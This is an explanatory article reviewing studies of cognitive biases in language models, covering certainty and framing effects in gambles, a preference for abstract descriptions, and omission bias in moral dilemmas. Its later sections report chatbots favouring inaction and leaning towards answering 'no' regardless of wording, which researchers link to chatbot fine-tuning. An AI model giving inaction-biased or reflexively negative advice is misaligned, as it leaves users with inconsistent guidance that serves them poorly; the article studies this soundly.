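### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gains and losses

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the $3,000 pair as gains and as losses, in the three contexts of their 18-bias study.

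| Context | GPT-3.5, gains | GPT-4, gains | Both models, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | No clear preference | Sure $3,000 | Sure loss |
| Choosing a supplier (inventory) | Weak lean towards the sure $3,000 | Sure $3,000 | Sure loss |
| Upgrading infrastructure (operations) | Gamble | Gamble | Sure loss |

Neither model had the human pattern of caution with gains and gambling with losses. The sure loss is also smaller than the gamble's average loss of $3,200. Both models therefore maximised expected value throughout in the operations context.

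Chen and colleagues judge rationality by expected value, so they count GPT-4's choice of the sure $3,000 as irrational and its choice of the sure loss as rational. Under expected utility theory, the two choices are consistent, because a person who is risk-averse enough would take both the sure gain and the sure loss, as GPT-4 did in the standard and inventory contexts.

The experiment can't show whether GPT-4 had the certainty effect, because it left out the scaled-down pair. Someone who values money by its square root would take the sure $3,000 (54.8 against 50.6) and also the 25% chance of $3,000 (13.7 against 12.6), without giving certainty any special weight. GPT-4's preference for the certain option could come from either the certainty effect or valuing money in this way.

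The business stories also contain reasons for choosing that are unrelated to the odds. In the supplier story, the sure gain comes from a "current, reliable supplier". In the infrastructure story, it comes from leaving capacity as it is, while the gamble is an upgrade that could help the company grow. GPT-4 may have favoured reliability in the supplier story and growth in the infrastructure story. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) tested five models on a range of scenarios and on a purely mathematical version of the decision. Its author came to see the meaning of the whole scenario as part of its framing.

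GPT-4 also avoided risk when neither option was certain. Another of the 18 tests offers a safer lottery that pays $5.50 or $4.50 with equal chances, and a riskier one that pays $9 or $1. Both have an expected value of $5. In a second version, the riskier lottery's top prize rises to $9.50, which raises its expected value to $5.25, but GPT-4 still preferred the safer lottery. Chen and colleagues report that risky choices fell by 84% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 when the expected values were equal, and by 93% when they were unequal.

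GPT-4 seemed less cautious in the operations version, about staffing an emergency room, but that version is flawed. Its amounts are costs, so raising the riskier plan's larger figure from $9,000 to $9,500 makes that plan worse. The other plan was then both safer and $250 cheaper on average, yet GPT-4 didn't clearly prefer it. This looks more like a failure to work out the costs than a greater willingness to take risks. The order of the options may also have contributed, because the safe plan was option B here and option A in the other two contexts. But order can't explain all of GPT-4's caution, since it was also cautious when the sure $3,000 was option B.

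### Lives saved and lives lost

People's support for a disease programme with a certain outcome fell from 72% to 22% when the outcome was described in deaths instead of lives saved. Chen and colleagues found no such reversal in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. GPT-4 preferred the certain option under both descriptions in every context, and GPT-3.5's preference varied with the context rather than the description.

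The only hint of an effect was with GPT-3.5 in the operations context, where a factory faces a strike, and it was not statistically significant. The two descriptions of that problem also differ in more than framing. The certain option relies on temporary labour and overtime in one and on modified production lines in the other, so a model could have a good reason to choose differently.

*A Warning for AI Biases at Work* describes a much larger framing test of the same June 2023 models. It was one of the six studies, and GPT-4 was biased in all six. The researchers told the models to answer as research participants and ran each condition 1,000 times. GPT-3.5 chose the risky option 84.93% of the time, and GPT-4 chose it 3.43% of the time.

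These figures mainly show opposite attitudes to risk, but they also limit how large the framing effect could have been. GPT-4 chose the risky option in 3.43% of trials overall, so if the two frames had equal numbers of trials, it chose that option in at most about 7% of trials under either frame. The frame therefore shifted its choices by at most about 7 percentage points, compared with 50 points among Tversky and Kahneman's respondents. For GPT-3.5 the limit is about 30 points. With thousands of answers, even a shift of a few points can be statistically significant, so GPT-4 could count as biased in this study but show no clear bias in Chen and colleagues' test, which used 30 calls per condition.

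GPT-4 did reverse its choice on another problem from Kahneman and Tversky. In one scenario, the user has received $1,000 and chooses between gaining $500 for certain and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In the other, the user has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios lead to the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, GPT-4, like most people, took the sure gain and gambled on the loss, and it did so in all 100 runs. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same, but Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both scenarios every time.

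These results may differ from those of Chen and colleagues because the options here have equal expected values, so a calculation gives no reason to accept the sure loss. But the disease programmes also have equal expected values, and GPT-4 kept to the certain one. The studies also differ in procedure, as *Behavioral Economics of AI* put both scenarios in a single prompt and asked for a brief explanation and a confidence rating, either of which might have affected the choices. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so GPT-4's response to framing remains hard to predict from one problem to another.

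### A test of the certainty effect itself

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) did include the scaled-down pair. Its control prompts offer choices such as a 25% chance of $3,000 or a 20% chance of $4,000. The treatment prompts raise the probabilities so that the smaller prize is certain. The researchers varied the prizes from $2,400 to $5,000, used several wordings and put the options in both orders, which gave 336 control prompts and 504 treatment prompts.

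The bias score is the share of treatment prompts on which the model picks the smaller prize, minus the same share for control prompts. A model that picks the smaller prize in 90% of treatment prompts and 70% of control prompts scores 0.20. A model that always maximises expected value scores 0, and so does one risk-averse enough to pick the smaller prize every time. The score therefore separates the certainty effect from ordinary risk aversion.

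The model text-davinci-003, which the researchers class as GPT-3.5, scored 0.67. GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, so the researchers also showed the models an example of an unrelated choice, such as between a white shirt and a black one. With this example, text-davinci-003 scored 0.43 and GPT-4 scored 0.20. All three scores were statistically significant.

The score of 0.67 is strong evidence of a real reversal. To get this score, text-davinci-003 must have picked the smaller prize in at least 67% of treatment prompts and at most 33% of control prompts. If it had a steady preference for the smaller prize and made random errors, the control figure would not be that far below 50%.

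GPT-4's score of 0.20 is weaker evidence. GPT-4 might prefer the smaller prize throughout but be more easily affected by wording or option order when the expected values are close. It would then pick the smaller prize less often in the control prompts and get a positive score without giving certainty any special weight. The published score doesn't rule this out because it is only the difference between the two shares.

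Some models have the opposite preference. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) reports a score of −0.13 for a fine-tuned version of OLMo, an open model, meaning that it picked the smaller prize less often when that prize was certain.

### Does the preference persist in newer models?

A common way to measure attitudes to risk is to find the certainty equivalent of a gamble, which is the sure amount that someone finds just as attractive. A certainty equivalent below the gamble's expected value indicates risk aversion. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) compares GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, with the people in a 1992 study by Tversky and Kahneman. These are the median certainty equivalents for a chance of winning $100:

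| Chance of $100 | Expected value | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | $5 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | $50 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | $95 |

People overvalued the 5% chance, and they valued $100 at $22 less when it became slightly less than certain. GPT-4o lowered its valuation by only $5, so its valuations show no certainty effect. However, asking for a dollar value encourages calculation, and GPT-4o might respond differently to a plain choice.

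Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chatbot models to choose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with gains and losses of up to £12. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano, took the gamble in at least 94% of trials where it had the higher expected value and in no more than 10% where it had the lower. When the two options had equal expected value, most of the nine gambled in only 11% to 38% of trials. The researchers switched the order of the options between trials, so a habit of picking the first or last option does not explain these results.

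Loss aversion was weak or absent. Estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ for the nine models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with 2.25 in the best-known human estimate and 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* reports an estimate of 1.54 for Qwen, a Chinese model.

Estimates of these parameters depend heavily on the formula used, so direct counts of choices are safer to compare across studies. Ge and colleagues tested 360 people and, from the same choices, estimated σ at 0.87 with one version of prospect theory and 0.04 with another. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports values of σ mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for models that the theory fits well, which suggests steady risk aversion, but values of λ both above and below 1.

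Ge and colleagues gave 20 models three pairs of options. One pair, $3,500 for certain or an 80% chance of $5,000, closely resembles the $3,000 problem. The models' choices fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, chose much as an expected-value maximiser would. The correlation between their choices and the maximiser's was between 0.86 and 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was below 0.5 for GPT-4.1 and other conversational models.

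Besides preferring certainty, the conversational models changed their choices with the order of the options and with a switch from gains to losses, to which they were more sensitive than people were. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the maximiser's, partly because the researchers had picked problems on which people tend to depart from expected value.

The most direct evidence of a change over time comes from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026). They offered successive OpenAI models a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens (a made-up currency) and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, which has an expected value of 10. For the full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

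Mikaelson and colleagues treat the last figure as perfect risk neutrality. The sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that gambles rather than take a sure 9 tokens, but takes a sure 10, has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. GPT-5.6 therefore also took the sure option when the two were equal, like most of the models that Marks and Vollberg tested. That choice doesn't lower the average payoff, so it shows at most a very mild preference for certainty.

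The model became cautious again when the amounts were large. In a separate test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the expected value, treating a sure $9.2 million as equal to an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. This is not clearly a bias, because many people would accept far less, and an extra million matters less to someone who already has several. But it means a test with small sums can't establish how a model will advise on large ones.

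GPT-5.6 Sol stayed close to risk-neutral in most of the realistic scenarios in the same study. The exception was a teachers' pension fund, with a choice between a sure annual return and an even chance of 12% or 2%. There, the model would accept a sure return more than a fifth below the gamble's 7% average. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that models have learned specific advice about prudent investing from their training text. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six scenarios, often after noting that the gamble had the higher expected value, so not all newer models have become risk-neutral.

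These three 2026 experiments show that OpenAI's newer models have largely lost the preference for safe options seen in 2023, at least on simple gambles. They don't show whether those models would still reverse a choice when a certain outcome becomes only probable, because none of them included a scaled-down pair like the one in *Instructed to Bias*.

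## Does ChatGPT favour abstract descriptions over concrete ones?

GPT-4 favoured abstract descriptions when the test was in words. It described everyday actions by their purpose more consistently than people do, and when it gave advice about laptops, it put performance ahead of convenience. With images, ChatGPT leaned towards detail. No calculation can show whether "getting nutrition" is a better description of eating than "chewing and swallowing", so the obvious way to judge whether the preference is a bias is to compare it with human behaviour. But psychologists now disagree about how people behave on these tests.

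### Construal level theory

Construal level is how abstractly someone represents a thing. A high-level construal of a friend's wedding concerns its general features, such as who will be there and whether the ceremony will be religious. A low-level construal concerns details, such as how to get there and whether one's clothes are creased. Construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began to develop in the 1990s, holds that people think more abstractly about things that are psychologically distant, which means far away in time or space, involving a person unlike oneself, or unlikely to happen. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a recent defence of the theory, argues that this is because general features change less over distance. A guest can't know a year ahead what the weather will be, but the purpose of the wedding will be the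 same.

The theory separates a product's desirability (why someone would want it) from its feasibility (how easily they can get or use it). Desirability belongs to high-level construal and feasibility to low-level construal. *More Expensive, More Attractive?*, a study of gift-giving, gives the example of a restaurant. The further off the visit is, the more the restaurant's appeal depends on the quality of its food and the less on how convenient it is to reach.

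The usual measure of construal level is the Behavior Identification Form, which lists 25 actions with two descriptions of each. For "locking a door", the concrete description is "putting a key in the lock", which says how it is done, and the abstract one is "securing the house", which says why. The score is the number of abstract descriptions a person chooses. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) checked five measures by directly asking people to imagine events in abstract or concrete terms. Only this form worked as intended on a computer.

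### GPT-4's answers

Sam Kirshner, who also worked on the 18-bias study, gave GPT-4 items of this kind for a 2024 paper called *GPT and CLT*. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How ChatGPT bias affects product recommendations*, an article from Kirshner's university, GPT-4 consistently chose the abstract descriptions. Kirshner calls this an "abstraction bias". The article doesn't give a percentage for GPT-4, but other research shows how people answer the same items. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, gave the full form to 485 students, who first imagined their lives either one day or one year ahead. These are some of the results:

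| Action | Abstract description | Chose it, one day ahead | Chose it, one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | Getting nutrition | 68% | 68% |
| Making a list | Getting organized | 50% | 54% |
| Locking a door | Securing the house | 65% | 70% |
| Caring for houseplants | Making the room look nice | 17% | 26% |

A model can look more abstract than people on a single item without generally preferring abstract descriptions. If it always gives the most common human answer, it will choose "getting nutrition" for eating every time, although about a third of the students did not. It would not look more abstract across the whole form, because most students in the one-day group chose the abstract description for 12 of the 25 actions and the concrete one for another 12, and they split evenly on making a list. A model that chose the abstract description throughout would therefore differ from people,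 and its answer about houseplants would be better evidence of this than its answer about eating.

The abstract descriptions also tend to sound more positive. The options for "greeting someone" are "saying hello" and "showing friendliness", and those for "resisting temptation" are "saying no" and "showing moral courage". People in a study by Calderon and colleagues rated the abstract descriptions as clearly more positive, and participants chose them more often where the difference was larger. People who rate chatbot responses may well reward a positive tone, so GPT-4 could have been choosing the more positive description rather than the more abstract one. This can be tested on the form, because the difference in positivity is large for some actions and almost absent for others. A preference for abstraction should appear across all the actions, but a preference for positive wording would appear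 mainly where the difference is large.

### Which laptop is worth more?

Kirshner also asked GPT-4 to advise buyers and sellers. One scenario compared a powerful but heavy laptop with a very light one that had half the specifications. GPT-4 advised sellers to charge more for the powerful laptop, which is what human sellers do. It also advised buyers to pay substantially more for it, although people are often unwilling to pay extra for power that makes a laptop less convenient.

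Kirshner argues that a seller, who deals with thousands of customers, is psychologically far from any one person's use of the laptop, while a buyer thinks about taking it to work or to a café. People's construal level therefore changes with their role, but GPT-4's stays high in both. In *How ChatGPT bias impacts product recommendations* (Wright, 2024), Kirshner says that ChatGPT strongly favoured better performance "even in scenarios where consumers prefer convenience".

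A simpler explanation is that GPT-4 was estimating market prices. Powerful laptops often cost more, and a model that relies on the prices in its training data will give buyers and sellers about the same price, however abstractly it represents a laptop. Kirshner is aware of the problem, and the advice to businesses in Wright's article includes wording prompts so that GPT does not rely too heavily on a product's past prices. A better test would use an invented type of product with no price history.

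GPT-4 preferred both abstract descriptions and performance, but this doesn't show that the first preference caused the second. A researcher could test whether it did by having the model describe a day of carrying each laptop around before it names a price. If abstraction is the cause, the difference in price should shrink.

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on newer models and published the results. In January 2024, Kirshner predicted that the preference for performance would persist as models changed, though with different recommendations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. OpenAI's models have since lost most of their caution about small gambles, so a preference found in GPT-4 may not have lasted either.

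### Images

Cahalane and Kirshner (2025), in *ChatGPT and CLT*, tested whether the preference for abstraction extends to images. They used hierarchical letters, which are large letters made of small copies of another letter, such as an H built from small Fs. People mostly matched the images with the large letter, a sign of attending to the whole, while ChatGPT mostly chose the small letter, a sign of attending to the parts. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it less likely that they found the pattern by trying many analyses. They also asked people to predict how ChatGPT would see the images. People generally expected it to be more concrete than themselves, but misjudged by how much.

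This result counts against a general tendency towards abstraction in ChatGPT, but it may have little bearing on the earlier finding. Reading a large letter depends on perception and choosing "securing the house" depends on language, so a model could do the two in unrelated ways. ChatGPT may also have had trouble making out the large shape. Even in people, the two kinds of test may not measure the same thing. Calderon and colleagues left out studies that used perceptual tests such as hierarchical letters, on the advice of an expert in the field.

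### Do people's construals change with distance?

Kirshner contrasts ChatGPT with people, whose construal level is supposed to be "fluid". The evidence for this has become much weaker. In Liberman and Trope's original experiment, 32 people completed most of the form while imagining the actions either tomorrow or next year. Those who imagined next year chose more abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how spread out individual scores are, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small. A later experiment with 68 students in New York found a difference of 0.55 standard deviations between imagining a new home near the city and one near Los Angeles.

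Calderon and colleagues repeated both experiments and designed similar ones for the other two kinds of distance. Seventy-eight laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. A positive figure in this table means people gave more abstract answers in the distant version, as the theory predicts.

| Distance | Near and distant versions | Original effect | New effect |
|---|---|---|---|
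| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A home near one's own city or near a faraway one | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | Actions of a similar or a dissimilar person | No suitable study | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | A 95% or 5% chance of having to help a friend move | No suitable study | 0.03 |

The effect of time was just large enough to distinguish from zero, at about a third of one extra abstract answer out of 19. The social result went against the theory because people chose more flattering descriptions for someone like themselves, and those were usually the abstract ones. After the researchers adjusted for this, the social effect was 0.006.

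*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* attributes the result to problems with the study's methods, including inattentive participants, poor translations, and weak or confusing descriptions of distance. The data weaken some of these criticisms. About 17% of participants failed a question about what they had been asked to imagine, but excluding them barely changed the estimates. The effects did not vary detectably by language or country, and they were no larger in laboratories where the near and distant versions felt further apart. Still, the critics report that a reanalysis of some of the data and a new experiment both show an effect of time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, another commentary, also raises questions about design and measurement, and it urges researchers to revise theories as evidence builds up instead of declaring that a theory has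 passed or failed.

A small effect of time remains plausible. Sánchez and colleagues found an effect of 0.28, with average scores of 12.6 out of 25 for one day ahead and 13.9 for one year ahead. Their participants spent a minute imagining the future, which may have made the distance more vivid. But Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished experiment with 897 people that found an effect of −0.18. Such results often stay unpublished, so the published record probably exaggerates the effect.

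Tests of the wider theory have gone no better. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) describes replications of 20 published studies, with 6,513 participants in total. Of these replications, 19 failed. Yet much applied research still takes the theory for granted. In *A systematic review of applications, manipulations and manipulation checks*, Saeed, Khan and colleagues (2025) found 86 articles that applied it to advertising and describe the link between distance and construal level as robust.

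These failures don't contradict Kirshner's finding that GPT-4 gives more abstract answers than people do, because that finding doesn't depend on whether people's answers change with distance. But if people score almost the same for tomorrow and next year, a model with a fixed construal level is not very different from them in that respect. Buyers and sellers may still value laptops differently for reasons unrelated to abstraction. For example, only the buyer has to carry the laptop.

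### When would the preference lead to bad advice?

Human behaviour is hard to use as a standard for bias here. GPT-4 matched people when it advised sellers but differed from them when it advised buyers, so the same preference counts as normal in one role and biased in the other. People also disagree with one another on most items of the form. Kirshner adds that people sometimes decide badly because their surroundings have put them at the wrong construal level, in which case a model that differed from them might give better advice.

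The user's needs are a more useful standard for judging a recommendation. Suppose a student is choosing between a powerful 15-inch laptop and a light 11-inch one at the same price. The student writes essays and carries the laptop on a long commute. In abstract terms, a laptop is for computing, and the larger one is better at it. But writing essays takes little computing power, so the student would gain almost nothing from the faster machine and would carry the extra weight every day. The 11-inch laptop is the better recommendation for this student, while the 15-inch one would suit someone who edits video at a desk.

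Recommending the powerful laptop would therefore be a fault only if the chatbot recommended it to both people after they had explained what they needed. Researchers could test for this with pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's needs, so that each prompt has a clearly better answer. Kirshner expects models to adjust their recommendations when the prompt includes a consumer's preferences, and advises including them. If that works, the tendency to favour performance will matter most when someone asks which laptop to buy and says nothing else. The chatbot could then ask how they plan to use it.

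## Does ChatGPT favour inaction in moral dilemmas?

In 2025, researchers reported that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two rival models usually endorsed inaction in realistic moral dilemmas, more often than people did. Most of the four also tended to answer "no", so reversing a question could reverse their advice. A larger test in 2026 found almost no preference for inaction in GPT-4o, and two newer OpenAI models have little or no tendency to answer "no". Giving opposite advice because of a question's wording is clearly inconsistent, but a preference for inaction is harder to judge because many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

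### Omission bias in people

Omission bias means preferring inaction to action when the consequences do not justify the preference. For example, suppose a disease kills 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5 in 10,000 through side effects. Vaccinating halves a child's risk of dying, yet some parents would refuse because a death from the vaccine would result from their own decision to act. The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron described this reluctance in 1990.

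People also judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. In a 1991 experiment by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron, a tennis player wants his opponent to eat a dish that will make the opponent ill. Many participants thought it worse to recommend the dish than to keep quiet while the opponent ordered it, although the intention and the result were the same. In *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* (2020), Jamison, Yay and Feldman successfully replicated, with 313 participants, an experiment from the 1991 paper.

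### Thirteen moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models either to give advice or to answer as a person would. In their first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 problems.

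Nine of the 22 scenarios were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The models were more altruistic than people in these. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, which set the greater good against a moral rule. Many came from history or earlier research. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) gives assisted suicide and whistleblowing as examples. Across the 13 dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and they preferred it more strongly than people did.

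That result alone doesn't establish an omission bias. If the question is "Do you act?", a model may answer "no" because it favours inaction or because it tends to answer "no" to any question.

### How reversing a question separates the two biases

A researcher can tell these tendencies apart by asking about the same situation in two ways. In an invented example, a model answers "no" to "Do you act?" 80% of the time and "no" to "Do you refrain?" 60% of the time. Saying "no" to refraining means acting, so the model acts in 20% of cases under the first wording and 60% under the second.

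Let i be the model's lean towards inaction and n its lean towards "no", both in percentage points away from an even split. A lean towards inaction lowers the share of cases in which the model acts under both wordings. A lean towards "no" lowers it when acting requires a "yes" and raises it when acting requires a "no":

50 − i − n = 20

50 − i + n = 60.

Adding the equations gives 100 − 2i = 80, so i is 10. Subtracting the top equation from the bottom gives 2n = 40, so n is 20. The model leans 10 points towards inaction and 20 points towards "no". A researcher who asked only "Do you act?" would have seen a 30-point lean and might have attributed all of it to omission bias.

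The calculation treats an even split as neutral, but it may not be. If acting would be a bad idea in most of the dilemmas, a sensible model will choose inaction more often. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model with people, or by changing the situation so that inaction leads to the opposite outcome.

Cheung and colleagues reworded their dilemmas in this way for a second study, with 474 people. The models again favoured inaction more than people did, and most of them also tended to answer "no", unlike people. GPT-4o may have been an exception, since an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports this tendency in every other model.

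The third study used everyday conflicts adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask if they behaved badly. A typical case involved a roommate who needed help. The researchers asked the models and 491 people about a behaviour and its opposite. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings. The four models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points, so wording affected even the least sensitive model about twice as much as it affected people.

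404 Media also reports that the models preferred inaction in questions about helping others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it required only inaction.

The same kind of calculation shows how the models could be both more altruistic than people and more inclined to do nothing. If h is the lean towards helping and i is the lean towards inaction, then 50 + h + i is 99.25 when helping requires no action, and 50 + h − i is about 50 when it requires action. Both h and i are therefore about 25 points, so the two leans cancelled out when helping required action, and the models' answers were similar to people's.

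A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a lean towards answering "no". 404 Media introduces the preference for inaction with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. It asks whether the person should leave the call to help, then whether the person should stay on it, and suggests that a language model would answer "no" both times. Those answers mean staying in the first case and leaving in the second, so they illustrate the lean towards "no" instead.

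Cheung and colleagues suspect that both biases come from the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

### Is the model avoiding action or following a rule?

If killing one person would save five, the consequences favour acting. Someone who refuses may be following the moral rule against killing, showing a general preference for inaction, or both. In 2017, the psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues published the CNI model, a statistical method for separating the influences of consequences (C), moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

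The method needs four versions of each dilemma. Acting does more good than harm in two versions and more harm than good in the other two. Within each pair, a moral rule forbids the action in one version and requires it in the other. For example, a police officer might have to decide in one version whether to torture a suspect, which a rule forbids, and in the other whether to stop a colleague from doing so, which a rule requires.

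The method assumes that people choose the option with the better consequences with probability C. When they don't, they follow the rule with probability N. When they do neither, they refrain from acting with probability I and act with probability 1 − I. If I is 0.5, they have no general preference between acting and refraining. The last column of this table shows the results for an invented group with C at 0.3, N at 0.5 and I at 0.8.

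| Moral rule | Acting does more | Chance of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the action | Good than harm | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 37% |
| Forbids the action | Harm than good | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 7% |
| Requires the action | Good than harm | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 72% |
| Requires the action | Harm than good | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 42% |

A researcher works backwards from the percentages to find C, N and I. Better consequences raise the chance of acting by 30 points under either rule, so C is 0.3. Changing the rule from forbidding to requiring the action raises the chance by 35 points. This increase equals (1 − C) × N, or 0.7 × N, so N is 0.5. The remaining 7% equals 0.7 × 0.5 × (1 − I), so I is 0.8.

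Another group might care more about rules, with N at 0.9, and have no general preference for inaction. In the usual dilemma, where a rule forbids an action that would do more good than harm, its members would act about 34% of the time, which is too close to the 37% in the table to tell the two groups apart. But when a rule required a beneficial action, they would act about 97% of the time, compared with 72% for the other group.

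Dolan reports that the models in Cheung and colleagues' first study preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule. That suggests a general preference for inaction (a high I) rather than strict obedience to rules (a high N).

The CNI estimates depend on participants seeing the dilemmas as the researchers do. Someone who doubts that torture would save any lives may refuse because of the consequences, but researchers using the method will attribute the refusal to the rule against torture or to a preference for inaction. If researchers only ask a chatbot whether to act, any tendency to answer "no" will increase I, the estimated preference for inaction, so they should also ask whether to refrain from acting.

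### Is it a mistake to favour omission?

Consequentialists judge choices only by their results, so they think it is a mistake to prefer inaction when acting would do more good. The philosopher James Rachels gave a famous argument for this view, using two imagined cases. In one, a man drowns his young cousin in the bath to gain an inheritance. In the other, a man intends to do the same but finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The second man seems no better than the first, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself.

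Defenders of the distinction reply that it can matter elsewhere even if it makes no difference in the bath case. Most people think that a surgeon must not kill a healthy patient to give five others the organs they need. Yet if a drug could save either one patient who needs all of it or five who each need a fifth, most would save the five and let the one die. Both cases set one life against five, so the difference seems to be that people have a stronger claim not to be killed than to be rescued.

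This defence is strongest when acting would harm one person for the sake of others. It is weak in the vaccine case because the same child faces both risks. Refusing the vaccine protects nobody else and makes the child more likely to die. The defence is also weak when a model prefers inaction even though acting would break no moral rule.

A chatbot may have practical reasons for caution, since it has only the information the user has typed, and some actions, such as leaving a job, are hard to undo. But waiting can also have irreversible effects, such as when a friend needs urgent help. Good advice depends on these differences, so an equally strong preference for inaction in every case is probably a fault.

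The tendency to answer "no" has no comparable defence. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you act?" and "Do you refrain?" about the same situation contradicts itself. The inconsistency is less clear when the questions are "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", because someone with no strong opinion could honestly answer "no" to both.

### A larger test with mirrored situations

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for omission bias by changing what happens if the person does nothing. In one pair of scenarios, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly hurt and suffering. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's instruction, and the question is whether to tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop the friend. If the driver does nothing, the deer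 keeps suffering in the first version and dies quickly in the second.

A model that cares about the outcome should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias. Their test has 218 pairs of scenarios, compared with 13 moral dilemmas in Cheung and colleagues' first study, and they gave it to 13 models. These are some of the results:

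| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, strongly preferred inaction or the word "no". GPT-4o answered "yes" to both questions slightly more often than it answered "no" to both, so it had no overall preference for inaction. This result is hard to reconcile with Cheung and colleagues' findings. The two studies used different dilemmas, and their differing results suggest that GPT-4o's preference for inaction in one set of dilemmas does not reliably predict its behaviour in another.

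The bias was weaker in larger models than in smaller ones from the same developer. The share of pairs with two "no" answers was 49% for the small version of Llama 3.1 and 11% for the large one. For Google's Gemma 3, it was 55% for the smaller version and 30% for the larger.

The test has a serious limitation, because answering "no" means choosing inaction in every question. A model that leans towards "no" will therefore seem to have an omission bias. In the notation used earlier, the test measures i and n together. Lee and colleagues could separate them by adding a reversed question to each scenario, such as whether to let the friend go ahead. Each pair would then have four questions instead of two.

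The percentages also depend on how Lee and colleagues chose the scenarios. They had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept only the scenarios that produced firm disagreement about the right outcome. Across the eight models in the main experiment, double "no" answers averaged about 30% for these scenarios but only 12% for the less contentious ones the researchers rejected.

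Answering "no" both times isn't always a mistake, either. A driver might think it wrong to order the deer's death but also wrong to interfere with a friend who has decided to end its suffering. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that either acting or not acting is morally better.

Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of reducing the bias. Asking the eight models to think step by step lowered the average rate of double "no" answers from 30% to 14%, but double "yes" answers rose from 6% to 14%. Pairs of answers that favoured the same outcome rose only from 64% to 72%, so about half of the apparent improvement was a switch to the opposite bias. Asking for a general moral principle before the answer also helped. When the models were told to give a tentative answer and then imagine the mirrored situation, double "no" answers rose to 57%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model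 that commits to inaction early then uses its later reasoning to justify that choice.

### The trolley and the footbridge

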